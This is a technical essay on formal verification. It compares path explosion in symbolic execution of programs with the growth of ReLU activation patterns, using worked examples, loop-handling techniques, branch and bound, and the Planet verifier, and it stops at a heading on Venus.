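# How the explosion of ReLU activation patterns differs from path explosion in programs

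## Program paths and activation patterns

Symbolic execution analyses a program by running it on symbols that stand for arbitrary inputs. The analyser follows both sides of every branch whose outcome depends on those symbols, exploring one path at a time. The main practical obstacle is path explosion. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, and it soon exceeds what any analyser can explore one by one. Neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) seem to raise the same problem. A ReLU outputs its input if that input is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is always in one of two states. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of states, and a proof about the network's behaviour on every input has to cover all the combinations that can occur.

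The resemblance has a precise basis, because anyone can rewrite such a network as a program with one branch per ReLU.

### Symbolic execution of a small program

Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo use a function of one integer x that is short enough to follow by hand:

```
r = 0
if x > 8:  r = x - 7
if x < 5:  r = x - 2
return r
```

A symbolic run starts with a symbol, α, in place of a number for x. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the analyser as tracking three things: the next statement to execute, a table that gives each variable's value as an expression in the input symbols, and a formula that collects what those symbols must satisfy for execution to reach this point. King (1976) named this formula the path condition in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing*. It starts as "true" because no branch has yet narrowed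 the inputs.

At the first `if`, α may or may not exceed 8, so the analyser forks, making two copies of its state. One copy adds α > 8 to its path condition and sets r to α − 7. The other adds α ≤ 8 and leaves r at 0. Each copy then reaches the second `if`, whose true side requires α < 5. Before following a side, the analyser passes the extended path condition to a constraint solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a formula or shows that there are none. Where α ≤ 8, both sides are possible, so the analyser forks again. Where α > 8, the solver shows that α cannot also be below 5, so the analyser drops the true side. Three of the four conceivable paths remain, and the solver supplies 9, 4 and 7 as their test inputs.

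A path is feasible if at least one allowed input produces it. King's rule for an `if` amounts to checking whether each of its two sides is feasible. If the path condition implies the branch condition, execution continues only on the true side. If it implies the negation, execution continues only on the false side. If it implies neither, execution forks. He stressed that forking is a property of one execution of an `if`, not of the statement itself. For example, the second `if` above forks on one path but not on the other.

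Two branches gave three paths here because one pair of conditions clashed, which can't happen when the conditions test unrelated parts of the input. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that compares the first byte of its input with "A", the second with "B" and the third with "C", each in its own `if`. Every combination of outcomes is possible, so there are eight paths, and n such checks make 2^n. A file parser can easily have thirty checks, which make more than a billion paths. Each open path also takes up memory. In KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution engine, every state has its own position in the code, stack, address space and constraints, according to *Directed Symbolic Execution for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). A loop whose length depends on the input can make the number of paths infinite.

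### A ReLU network written as code

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The result, z, is the neuron's pre-activation. Each neuron in the hidden layers, those between input and output, then applies a function to z before passing it on. In a ReLU network, this function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Without this step, stacking layers would gain nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which are fixed by the time anyone tries to prove things about the network.

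The following network, chosen by hand so that every step fits on a line, will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −2 and 2. Its first layer has three neurons and its second layer has one:

```
z1 = x1
z2 = x2
z3 = x1 + x2 - 1
z4 = h1 + h2 - h3 - 1/2
```

Here h1 = ReLU(z1), and the other h's are defined the same way. The square of allowed inputs is the input region, the set of inputs for which someone wants to prove a property.

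A neuron's phase on a given input is on if z is above 0 and off otherwise. The list of all phases is the activation pattern. Tracing two inputs gives two patterns:

| | Input (1, 1) | Phase | Input (0.2, 0.2) | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 1 | on | 0.2 | on |
| z2 | 1 | on | 0.2 | on |
| z3 | 1 | on | −0.6 | off |
| z4 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | on | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0 − 0.5 = −0.1 | off |

*Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) uses the convention above for z = 0, while *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) counts it as on. The network's output is the same either way, because both phases map 0 to 0.

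Nothing in the four formulas looks like a branch, and Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, list the usual absence of branching among the difficulties of applying symbolic execution to networks. Their way round it is to write max(0, z) as an `if`. The example then becomes an ordinary program:

```
z1 = x1
if z1 > 0: h1 = z1   else: h1 = 0
z2 = x2
if z2 > 0: h2 = z2   else: h2 = 0
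z3 = x1 + x2 - 1
if z3 > 0: h3 = z3   else: h3 = 0
z4 = h1 + h2 - h3 - 1/2
if z4 > 0: h4 = z4   else: h4 = 0
```

In *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, Schlüter and Nolte (2022) turn this into general rules, with the weighted sums of a layer becoming an assignment and each ReLU becoming one `if`. They also consider treating a whole layer as a single case distinction. For a layer of n neurons, that would take 2^n cases in the program text, compared with n two-way branches when each neuron has its own `if`. The number of paths through the code is the same in both versions. With one `if` per neuron, the program text grows in proportion to the network's size, while the number of conceivable paths doubles with every neuron added, as it does with every byte check in Bailey and Nicholas's function.

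Input (0.2, 0.2) takes the true side of the first two branches and the false side of the last two, and this sequence of branches is its activation pattern. Inputs with the same pattern follow the same computational path, as *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) puts it. Some patterns, like some program paths, are infeasible. No input has z1 and z2 off and z3 on, because if x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ 0, then x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ −1. A symbolic executor would discard that combination for the same reason it discards a path that requires both α > 8 and α < 5.

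The match between patterns and paths depends on this particular translation. A processor can compute max(0, z) without a jump, in which case the machine code has a single path but the network still has all its patterns, so the patterns are more basic than the paths.

The translation also produces a restricted kind of program, in which crossing from one path to another changes the slope of the output but never makes its value jump. *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) studies the reverse question of which if-then-else statements a ReLU network can reproduce, and finds that the two branches must give the same value wherever the condition switches. No ReLU network can compute the Waterloo function exactly when x can be any real number, because r jumps from 0 to just over 1 as x passes 8.

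### What a fixed pattern leaves to solve

Suppose the first three phases are on, on and off. Then h1 = x1, h2 = x2 and h3 = 0, and the second layer's pre-activation reduces to z4 = x1 + x2 − 1/2. This expression no longer contains any `max` operations, so it is an affine function of the inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant).

This happens in every ReLU network. Once the phase of a neuron is fixed, its ReLU multiplies z by 1 or by 0. For a whole layer with weight matrix W and bias vector b, the output is D(Wx + b), where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Feeding the first layer's output into the second gives the pre-activations

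W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂),

which is again one matrix times x plus one vector. The same step works for any number of layers. A symbolic executor can therefore store everything it needs to know about the values on a path as a single matrix and a single vector. Schlüter and Nolte call this a key difference from regular programs. In the language that King analysed, a program may multiply one variable by another, so that repeated assignments build up polynomials of higher and higher degree. A network only ever multiplies its variables by fixed weights, and the degree stays at one.

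The path condition inherits this simplicity. Each branch tests the sign of a pre-activation, and on a fixed path each pre-activation is affine in the inputs, so each test is a linear inequality. For the pattern of (0.2, 0.2) the four tests are

x1 > 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 + x2 ≤ 1/2.

The inequalities describe a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2), minus the two edges that the strict inequalities exclude. Every input in that set has this pattern. The set of all inputs that share an activation pattern is called an activation region. Linear inequalities define a convex polytope, which is a convex shape with flat sides, so any ReLU network divides the input region into convex polytopes and is a single affine function on each.

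Linear programming can then answer questions about one region. It maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and fast, mature algorithms exist for it. For example, finding how large z4 can get under the pattern on, on, off, on means maximising x1 + x2 − 1/2 subject to x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and 1/2 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 1. One calculation covers the region's infinitely many inputs and gives a maximum of 1/2, reached wherever x1 + x2 = 1. *E-Globe* (2026), a paper on proving properties of networks, states the general fact that, with all phases fixed, the set of possible inputs is a polyhedron and the remaining problem is a linear program.

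That calculation replaced "greater than" with "at least", because linear programming does not handle strict inequalities. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) builds the same relaxation into its definitions by allowing z = 0 in both phases. The relaxation does not affect bounds on the output, since both phases agree at 0. It can matter when checking whether a pattern occurs, because a pattern might satisfy the relaxed inequalities only at points where some neuron that should be on has z exactly 0. A standard solution is to maximise t while requiring z to be at least t for every neuron that should be on. The pattern is feasible exactly when the maximum is positive. For the triangle above, the maximum is 1/4, reached at (1/4, 1/4).

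Path conditions in ordinary programs give no such guarantee. Baldoni and colleagues discuss a function that writes 5 into cell i of a two-cell array and then reads cell j, with both i and j symbolic. Because i is unknown, the analyser must either fork once for each possible cell or encode the possibilities in nested if-then-else expressions. If a pointer could refer to any place in memory, there are too many cases to manage. Other programs compare strings or call library code that the analyser cannot inspect. Even for the toy language in his paper, which has integers and multiplication, King called the theorem proving required by its branches "mechanically impossible" in general. Solvers have improved greatly since then, but Bailey and Nicholas still rank constraint solving as the main bottleneck and nonlinear arithmetic among the hard cases.

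The advantage of networks needs two qualifications. First, the linear inequalities can be long. On a trained network, each may involve hundreds of inputs, and Gopinath and colleagues found that even path conditions with a single symbolic variable could strain a general-purpose solver because of the parsing and simplifying involved. Second, the linear program describes a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas a network running on a computer rounds at every step. Bailey and Nicholas count floating-point arithmetic among the open problems of symbolic execution, and writing the network as code does not remove this problem.

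Even so, a single path through a network is about as easy to analyse as a path can be. Schlüter and Nolte call these networks an "extremely benign use case" for symbolic execution, but they judge exhaustive symbolic execution of practical networks to be almost always infeasible because there are too many paths. A network with 100 neurons, which they consider a low figure for a model of interest, already has 2^100 conceivable activation patterns, or about 10^30. The difficulty in ReLU networks is almost entirely the number of paths, whereas in ordinary programs the formula for a single path may also be hard to analyse.

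Program analysts have spent decades on path explosion. They prune infeasible paths early, merge paths that have become similar, summarise a function once and reuse the summary, explore unrelated inputs separately, and steer the search towards code that no test has reached. Many of these tools will run on a network written as code, but it is less clear whether they help, since general rules for branches can give loose bounds even on a single ReLU. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (2026) applies one such rule to the two-branch program for ReLU, to bound how many new output signs can appear for each new sign among the inputs. The rule adds the contributions of the two branches and gives a bound of 2, but the true bound is 1, because a new input sign can affect only one branch. Each remedy for path explosion likewise relies on some feature of the programs it was designed for, such as a loop that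 repeats the same work or a branch that ignores most of the input. How well these remedies work on activation patterns therefore depends on which of those features a network shares.

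## Why every activation pattern has the same finite length

Thirty byte checks can give a program more than a billion paths, but the program text at least fixes that number. A loop removes the limit if its number of iterations depends on the input. Take a function of one integer n:

```
while n > 0:
    n = n - 1
```

With α standing for n, the analyser reaches the loop test knowing nothing about α, so it forks. One copy leaves the loop with α ≤ 0. The other subtracts 1, returns to the test and has to decide whether α − 1 > 0. Both outcomes are possible, so it forks again, and this continues without end:

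| Iterations | Path condition | Loop tests on the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | α ≤ 0 | 1 |
| 1 | α = 1 | 2 |
| 2 | α = 2 | 3 |
| k | α = k | k + 1 |

Each run of the function stops, but the function has a path for every number of iterations. King called the branching record of a symbolic run an execution tree and noted that this tree is infinite for most programs.

His analysis assumes integers of any size. With 32-bit integers, the tree for this loop has only about two billion paths. But Baldoni and colleagues give an example of a loop that reads a new number at each iteration and stops at the first one that is not positive. Its path with k iterations requires α₁ > 0, ..., αₖ > 0 and αₖ₊₁ ≤ 0, and k has no limit even if every number fits in a byte.

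Branches inside a loop add more paths. Obdržálek and Trtík (2011), in *Efficient Loop Navigation for Symbolic Execution*, attribute the huge number of paths through a single loop to both the number of iterations and the different routes through the loop body. With one two-way branch in the body, k iterations allow up to 2^k paths.

### The loops in a network never fork

A network written as code has loops too. The running example avoids them only because its sums are short enough to write out. In the program that Gopinath and colleagues generate, each neuron has a `for` loop that multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products, followed by one `if` for the ReLU. Their network for recognising handwritten digits takes 784 pixels as input, so this loop runs 784 times for each neuron in the first hidden layer, whatever the image shows.

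The loop test compares a counter with the size of a layer, and both are ordinary numbers on every path. Each test therefore has only one possible outcome, and a symbolic executor runs the loop as a normal interpreter would. King noted more generally that one symbolic execution covers all inputs if a program's control flow doesn't depend on them.

The only remaining branches are at the ReLUs. In a network with N ReLUs, every path passes each of the N `if` statements exactly once, because neither phase of a neuron skips a later neuron or repeats an earlier one. Every activation pattern is therefore a list of N phases, and there are at most 2^N patterns, or fewer if some are infeasible. The running example has N = 4 and at most 16 patterns. The digit network has three hidden layers of ten neurons, so N = 30 and there are at most 2^30 patterns (about 1.07 billion).

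Paths through ordinary programs vary much more in length. In *KLEE*, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler tested 89 standard Unix utilities and counted the distinct branches each generated test passed. The average was 76, the median 53 and the maximum 512.

Every path decides the same number of phases, but some paths fork fewer times than others. In the running example, once z1 and z2 are off, z3 must also be off, which leaves z4 at −1/2. That path decides four phases but forks only twice, while the path of input (0.2, 0.2) forks at all four neurons.

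Any loop-free program has finitely many paths, since no path can pass the same statement twice. This includes deep networks, which Sotoudeh, Tao and Thakur's *SyReNN*, a paper on a tool that splits networks into their linear pieces, describes as "loop-free programs". However, a loop-free program's paths can differ in length, and ending some of them early can greatly reduce their number. For example, a parser that makes thirty byte checks and rejects the file at the first wrong byte has only 31 paths, one for each check that can fail and one for a file that passes them all. A ReLU network has no early exit, because a neuron that is off outputs 0 and the calculation continues.

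In a recurrent network, activation patterns all have the same finite length only if the sequence length is fixed. The network processes a sequence one element at a time, using the same weights at each step and passing some numbers on to the next. If the length of the sequence is symbolic, the loop over its elements forks just as the `while` loop does. Fixing the length at T lets an analyst write the steps out one after another, which is called unrolling. With M ReLUs per step, every pattern then has TM phases, and there are at most 2^(TM) patterns. A proof about the unrolled network covers only sequences of length T.

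### Loop bounds, summaries and invariants

Much of the work on path explosion deals with loops. Păsăreanu and Visser discuss ways to limit the possibly infinite number of symbolic states in looping programs. *Characteristic Studies of Loop Problems for Structural Test Generation via Symbolic Execution* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2013) lists bounded iteration, heuristics and summarisation as ways to handle loops.

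Bounded iteration means abandoning any path that goes round a loop more than a set number of times. With a limit of three, the `while` loop gives four complete paths, for α ≤ 0 and for α = 1, 2 and 3. These are real executions, so any error on them is a real error. The analysis does not cover larger α, and Baldoni and colleagues warn that this common method can easily miss interesting paths. Users of KLEE also restrict the size of the input, which limits the number of iterations of any loop that reads it. In one example, Cadar and colleagues test the Unix tool `tr` with up to three command-line arguments of up to ten characters each.

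On the digit network, a limit of 784 or more iterations has no effect, and a lower limit stops every path before the first neuron's sum is complete. No inputs need fewer iterations, so a bound can't separate a manageable part of the problem from the rest. Fixing the input size excludes no inputs, because the network accepts only 784-pixel images.

A loop summary describes the effect of any number of iterations in one formula. After κ iterations of the `while` loop, n equals α − κ. The loop runs iteration κ only if n was positive before that iteration's subtraction, so α − κ + 1 > 0, and it stops after iteration κ only if α − κ ≤ 0. For integers, these two conditions give κ = α. The final value of n is therefore 0 if α is positive and α otherwise, so the infinite table above reduces to two cases.

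*Compact Symbolic Execution* (Trtík, 2012) builds such descriptions, called templates, before the symbolic run begins. One of its examples searches an array for a value. Ordinary symbolic execution forks at every cell, and the tree is infinite because the array's length is symbolic. The template replaces all the iterations with a single node that has two exits, one for finding the value and one for reaching the end of the array. The tree becomes finite, but the constraint solver has more to do. For instance, the path condition for leaving by the first exit after κ iterations must require that none of the first κ cells held the value, with κ itself unknown.

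Loop summaries work if successive iterations are regular. According to Baldoni and colleagues (2018), early methods could handle only loops that add a fixed amount to each variable, and nested loops and irregular branching were still among the open problems. *Abstracting Path Conditions for Effective Symbolic Execution* (Trtík, 2018) handles branches by accepting some imprecision. Its algorithm expresses each variable in terms of how many times execution took each route through the loop, then merges the results into one condition that every real path satisfies but some impossible paths may satisfy too.

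The loop that adds up a neuron's inputs is regular enough to summarize, but it has only one path, so a summary would save nothing. The forks come from repeating the `if` for each neuron in a layer. Each neuron has its own trained weights, and in general no short formula in κ gives the weights of the κ-th neuron. An exact summary would therefore have to list all the weights and both phases of every neuron, which would only restate the layer.

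A loop invariant is a statement that holds every time execution reaches the top of a loop, and it lets us reason about the loop without following its iterations. Pezzè and Young (2007) recommend placing one inside a loop as an assertion to reason about a potentially infinite number of paths. King's main example of a looping program raises X to the power Y. It starts with Z = 1 and J = 1, then multiplies Z by X and adds 1 to J while J ≤ Y. The invariant is Z = X^(J−1). It holds at the start because X^0 = 1, and each iteration preserves it because both sides gain a factor of X. These two checks cover infinitely many paths. If Y is at least 0, the loop ends with J = Y + 1, so Z = X^Y.

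Widening is a way of finding invariants automatically. Suppose an analyser tracks the range of a counter that starts at 0 and grows by 1. The range grows from [0, 0] to [0, 1] to [0, 2] and never settles. Widening replaces the growing limit with infinity, and the analyser then confirms that another iteration stays within [0, ∞). This makes the range less precise but allows the analysis to stop. Baldoni and colleagues describe a method that finds invariants this way during symbolic execution and uses them to discard paths that cannot reach an error.

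Both techniques deal with an unknown number of returns to the same point in the code. Execution passes from each layer of a network to the next only once, so there is no general iteration to check and no growing range to widen. An analyst can still state facts between layers that hold for every activation pattern. In the running example, the inputs lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and h3 lies between 0 and 3. Substituting these ranges into z4 = h1 + h2 − h3 − 1/2 gives −3.5 ≤ z4 ≤ 3.5 without forking.

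The true range is only −0.5 to 1.5. The calculation allows z4 = 3.5 because it treats h1, h2 and h3 as independent. That value would need h1 = h2 = 2 and h3 = 0, but inputs of 2 and 2 make h3 equal to 3. One pass through the layers always finishes, but its bounds may be too loose to prove the property. Tightening them requires splitting on phases or tracking how the neurons relate to each other.

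### Depth limits cut every path before the output

A depth limit stops each path after a set number of decisions. Iterative deepening repeats the search with increasing limits, and gives the analyser usable results from the first round. For the `while` loop, a limit of three decisions completes the paths for α ≤ 0, α = 1 and α = 2, and each additional decision allowed completes one more path.

Deepening can even lead to a proof about all depths. Baldoni and colleagues describe a method that unrolls loops to a fixed depth and derives a condition explaining why the explored paths did not reach an error. If this condition is also a loop invariant, it rules out the error after any number of iterations. The method may run forever on programs whose invariants must join alternatives with "or".

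In a network, all paths evaluate the same neurons in the same order, so the same limit, if it is below N, stops them all at the same neuron. In the running example, a limit of three stops every path before z4. On the digit network, a limit of 25 stops every path halfway through the third hidden layer. The analyser may then hold up to 2^25 partial paths, about 34 million, none of which has a score for any digit. It gets scores only with a limit of at least 30, which admits every path.

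Repeating the search makes this worse, because the 29 rounds that produce no output can generate 2^30 − 2 partial paths in total, almost as many as the conceivable patterns in the full search.

A partial path can still be useful if the analyser bounds the output instead of waiting to compute it. Suppose the property to prove is z4 ≤ 0. Once z1 and z2 are off, h1 and h2 are 0, so z4 = −h3 − 1/2. Since h3 is never negative, z4 is at most −1/2, and this part of the input region needs no further decisions. Branch and bound splits the input region by the phase of a neuron, bounds the output in each part, and splits a part again only if the bound doesn't settle the property. Some parts therefore finish after a few decisions and others after many. The search may also take the neurons in a different order from the code.

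### Preferring short paths

Other methods keep all the paths but prioritize which to explore first. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before returning to the last unexplored branch. It uses little memory but can get stuck in loops. If it always takes the true side of the `while` test, it never leaves the loop or produces a test input. Breadth-first search extends all paths in parallel, so it finds the exits for α ≤ 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn. Baldoni and colleagues report that some tools use it for this reason, despite its higher memory use.

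On a network, unlike on a program, depth-first search has the advantage. It cannot get trapped, because it reaches an output after N decisions, and it never stores more than N postponed alternatives. Breadth-first search may have to store 2^(N−1) partial patterns before it completes the first one. For the digit network, depth-first search stores at most 30 alternatives, while breadth-first search may store up to 537 million partial patterns.

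KLEE alternates random path selection with a search guided by code coverage. Random path selection uses a tree of all the forks so far, whose leaves are the states still running. It starts at the root and picks a side at random at each fork, so it chooses a state below d forks with probability 2^−d. Suppose one side of the first fork leads to a single state and the other to a loop that has already produced 999. A uniform choice among states would pick the single state once in 1,000 times, whereas random path selection picks it half the time. Cadar and colleagues wanted to prevent such a loop from starving the rest of the program. They also reasoned that states near the root have fewer constraints and so more freedom to reach new code.

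An endless loop can't cause starvation in a network, because at most 2^(N−d) patterns can follow once d phases are fixed. A state near the root has evaluated fewer neurons, so preferring it delays the first output. Random path selection would still favour some patterns, because a pattern's probability depends on the number of forks on its path. If it drew complete patterns from the running example, it would pick the one with every neuron off with probability 1/4 and the pattern of (0.2, 0.2) with probability 1/16. This bias favours patterns whose early phases determine the later ones, but those patterns aren't necessarily more likely to violate a property.

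Baldoni and colleagues also describe a search that prefers the state with the shortest route through the code to a target statement. In a network, all states waiting at the same neuron are equally far from the output, so this measure can rank states by how many neurons they have evaluated but can't distinguish between two patterns at the same stage.

### Exhaustive search always ends

Baldoni and colleagues explain that exhaustive symbolic execution is sound and complete for any decidable analysis, meaning that it finds all unsafe inputs and never reports a safe one as unsafe. For a program with an input-dependent loop, this guarantee may have no practical value, because infinitely many paths may remain however long the analyser runs.

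The search must end for a network with N ReLUs, because there are at most 2^N patterns and linear programming can settle the property on each one if linear inequalities describe it. Branch and bound must also end, whatever order it follows, provided that every split fixes a phase that was still open and that it finds an exact solution to the linear program once all phases are fixed.

Sotoudeh and colleagues use a small network that shows how a finite list of checks can cover infinitely many inputs. It computes ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 2. Their method cuts this interval wherever a pre-activation changes sign, here at 0 and 1. The function is linear on each of the three pieces, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of pieces. Its values at −1, 0, 1 and 2 are −1, 0, −1 and −1, so the output stays between −1 and 0 on the whole interval.

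The number of pieces can grow exponentially in the worst case, although Sotoudeh and colleagues did not encounter this growth in their experiments on one- and two-dimensional input sets. The obstacle to completeness is therefore the amount of computation, which can be enormous. At a billion linear programs per second, checking all 2^100 conceivable patterns of a network with 100 neurons would take about 40 trillion years.

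## How earlier layers constrain later phases

2^100 counts every list of 100 phases, including lists that no input can produce. In the running example, six of the 16 conceivable patterns never occur. Neurons in the same layer share their inputs, and a later neuron's pre-activation combines the outputs of earlier neurons, so some phases rule out others. A verifier that detects these conflicts early can skip infeasible patterns without solving a linear program for each one.

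### Bent hyperplanes

The pre-activation of a first-layer neuron is the same affine function of the inputs everywhere, so it equals 0 along a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. With two inputs, this is a line. In the running example, the three first-layer neurons switch along the lines x1 = 0, x2 = 0 and x1 + x2 = 1. These lines cut the square of allowed inputs into seven regions, one for each feasible first-layer pattern. The eighth pattern (off, off, on) is infeasible, as shown earlier.

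Neuron 4 has no single switching line. Its pre-activation is z4 = h1 + h2 − h3 − 1/2, and each h is 0 if its neuron is off, so the first three phases determine which terms remain. If they are on, off and on, for instance, then h1 = x1, h2 = 0 and h3 = x1 + x2 − 1. The two x1 terms cancel and leave z4 = 1/2 − x2. Since neuron 2 is off, x2 is at most 0, so z4 is at least 1/2 and neuron 4 must be on. The same calculation for every first-layer pattern gives:

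| Neurons 1, 2, 3 | z4 | Range of z4 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 1/2 | 1/2 | on |
| on, on, off | x1 + x2 − 1/2 | −1/2 to 1/2 | on or off |
| on, off, on | 1/2 − x2 | 1/2 to 3/2 | on |
| off, on, on | 1/2 − x1 | 1/2 to 3/2 | on |
| on, off, off | x1 − 1/2 | −1/2 to 3/2 | on or off |
| off, on, off | x2 − 1/2 | −1/2 to 3/2 | on or off |
| off, off, off | −1/2 | −1/2 | off |

Four of the rows allow one phase for neuron 4 and three allow both, which makes ten feasible patterns.

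The three rows with both phases also show where neuron 4 switches. Its boundary enters the square on the left at (−2, 1/2) and runs along x2 = 1/2 to (0, 1/2). It then follows the line x1 + x2 = 1/2 to (1/2, 0) and continues down along x1 = 1/2. The boundary bends once where neuron 1 switches and once where neuron 2 does.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) calls these surfaces bent hyperplanes. It shows that within each activation region of the preceding layers, a neuron's switching surface lies on a single hyperplane, so it can bend only where it meets the surface of an earlier neuron. There are exceptions, but they have probability zero when the weights and biases are drawn from a continuous distribution. For example, if neuron 4 had a bias of exactly 0 instead of −1/2, z4 would be 0 throughout the bottom-left quarter of the square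 instead of along a line. The paper also proves that the activation regions are the pieces left after removing all the switching surfaces from the input space. In the example, the three straight lines leave seven pieces, and the bent line cuts three of them in two.

The size of a bend depends on the weights. Let a_j be the vector of input coefficients of first-layer neuron j, w_j the weight that connects it to a given second-layer neuron, and d_j its phase, written as 1 for on and 0 for off. The second-layer neuron then has the coefficients

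d₁w₁a₁ + d₂w₂a₂ + ... + dₘwₘaₘ.

When neuron j turns on, it adds w_j a_j to the sum. For example, crossing x1 = 0 from left to right below neuron 3's line adds (1, 0) to the coefficients of z4. Where neuron 2 is on, the coefficients change from (0, 1) to (1, 1), and the boundary changes from horizontal to diagonal.

Each layer adds its phases to the formula for later neurons. In the digit network of Gopinath and colleagues, which has three hidden layers of ten neurons each, a second-layer neuron can have up to 2^10 = 1,024 affine forms and a third-layer neuron up to 2^20, about a million. The coefficients of the third layer are the rows of W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁. Each pixel's coefficient is a sum over 100 routes, each through one first-layer neuron and one second-layer neuron. A route contributes only if both its neurons are on, so an earlier phase may have no effect. If an entire layer is off, every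 later pre-activation is constant, which fixes all later phases.

### Dependence, implication and correlation

A neuron depends on an earlier phase if that phase affects the inequality that decides the neuron's own phase. One phase implies another if every input in the input region that produces the first also produces the second. Two phases are correlated if they tend to occur together on some set of data. Of these relations, only implication justifies skipping a pattern in a proof.

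Neuron 4 depends on neuron 1, because x1 drops out of z4 in some rows of the table when neuron 1 is off. But neither phase of neuron 1 determines the phase of neuron 4. When neuron 1 is on, neuron 4 is on at (1, 1) and off at (0.2, 0.2). When neuron 1 is off, neuron 4 is on at (−1, 1) and off at (−1, −1).

The phases of neurons 1 and 4 are nevertheless strongly correlated. If we draw inputs uniformly from the square, neuron 4 is on about 86% of the time when neuron 1 is on, and 37.5% of the time when neuron 1 is off. If a verifier assumed that neuron 4 was on whenever neuron 1 was on, its proof would not cover a strip of inputs that includes (0.2, 0.2).

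The table shows that neuron 4 is on whenever neuron 3 is on. The inequalities h1 ≥ x1 and h2 ≥ x2 also prove this without listing regions. They imply that h1 + h2 is at least x1 + x2, which equals z3 + 1. If neuron 3 is on, h3 = z3, so z4 is at least (z3 + 1) − z3 − 1/2 = 1/2, and neuron 4 is on. Equivalently, if neuron 4 is off, neuron 3 must be off.

Implications can also hold between neurons that do not feed into each other. In the original square, neuron 3 can be on or off when neuron 1 is off, since x2 can be as large as 2. Suppose we shrink the input region so that both inputs lie between −2 and 3/4. If neuron 1 is off, then x1 ≤ 0, so z3 ≤ 3/4 − 1 = −1/4 and neuron 3 must be off. This implication depends on the input region as well as the network, since we changed the region but not the weights.

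Some implications between neurons hold only under certain earlier phases. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* analyses a network with two neurons in its first layer and four in its second, of which only 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns occur. If only the first neuron of the first layer is on, the four second-layer neurons turn on one after another as its output passes 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, so if the fourth is on, the other three are too. If only the second neuron of the first layer is on, the second-layer neurons turn on in the reverse order, so if the first of them is on, the other three are too. If both first-layer neurons are on, there is no fixed order, and 11 of the 16 second-layer patterns occur. A verifier that looked only for implications valid over the whole input region would miss the two orderings.

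Dense connections make each neuron depend on many earlier ones, but they can also make it rarer for a single earlier phase to determine a later one. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 earlier outputs, each between 0 and 1, and has a bias of −50. Its pre-activation can reach 50. Turning off one earlier neuron lowers this limit to 49, which doesn't settle the later neuron's phase. Bounds of this kind can prove that it is off only once at least 50 of the earlier neurons are off. By contrast, a neuron with two such inputs and a bias of −1 is off as soon as either earlier neuron is off.

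### Implied phases in Planet

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) presents Planet, a verifier that looks for implied phases during its search. Planet combines a linear-programming solver with a SAT solver, which searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The SAT solver chooses phases, and the linear-programming solver checks whether the choices so far could be feasible.

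Before the search, Planet calculates lower and upper bounds for every neuron. Each time the SAT solver fixes a phase, Planet updates the bounds through the network. If a neuron's new bounds exclude one of its phases, the neuron must be in the other phase, which may fix the phases of more neurons. In the running example, turning neurons 1 and 2 off keeps z4 at or below −1/2, so neuron 4 must be off.

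Bounds can also propagate from later layers to earlier ones. Suppose we are looking for an input that turns neuron 4 on, and we have already assumed that neuron 1 is off. Then h2 − h3 must exceed 1/2. Because h3 is never negative, h2 must exceed 1/2 too, so neuron 2 must be on.

Ehlers compares bound propagation to unit propagation, the step in which a SAT solver fills in values that its earlier choices force. Bound propagation takes time proportional to the size of the network, so it is much faster than solving a linear program. But it misses implications that depend on neurons sharing inputs. If we turn neuron 3 on in the running example, the bounds on h3 remain 0 and 3, and those on z4 remain −3.5 and 3.5, so bound propagation does not find that neuron 4 must be on.

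Planet's linear program can detect this conflict. For each undecided ReLU, the program replaces h = max(0, z) with three linear inequalities: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and an upper limit on h that rises in a straight line from the lowest value of z to the highest. The proof above used two of these inequalities, h1 ≥ x1 and h2 ≥ x2. With neuron 3 on and neuron 4 off, the program has no solution, so Planet can discard that combination. Planet repeats this feasibility check before each new decision.

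The same linear program also yields weaker facts about groups of neurons. Planet uses it to minimize the outputs of the undecided ReLUs. If they can't all be 0, at least one of these neurons must be on, and Planet passes this to the SAT solver.

This approximation still loses information about how neurons in a layer vary together, because it relaxes each neuron separately. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes this loss and describes k-ReLU, a method that recovers some of the information by treating several neurons jointly.

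Ehlers's timings cover the whole tool, so we cannot tell from them how much time the implied phases saved. On 500 problems about predicting vehicle collisions, the general-purpose solvers Gurobi and Yices were too slow to be practical on their own. Adding Planet's linear approximation to Gurobi's input made Gurobi slightly faster than Planet on most problems. Ehlers attributes this to Gurobi being a highly optimised commercial product, but the speedup suggests that the approximation accounted for much of Planet's advantage over the unaided solvers.

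### Dependency analysis in Venus

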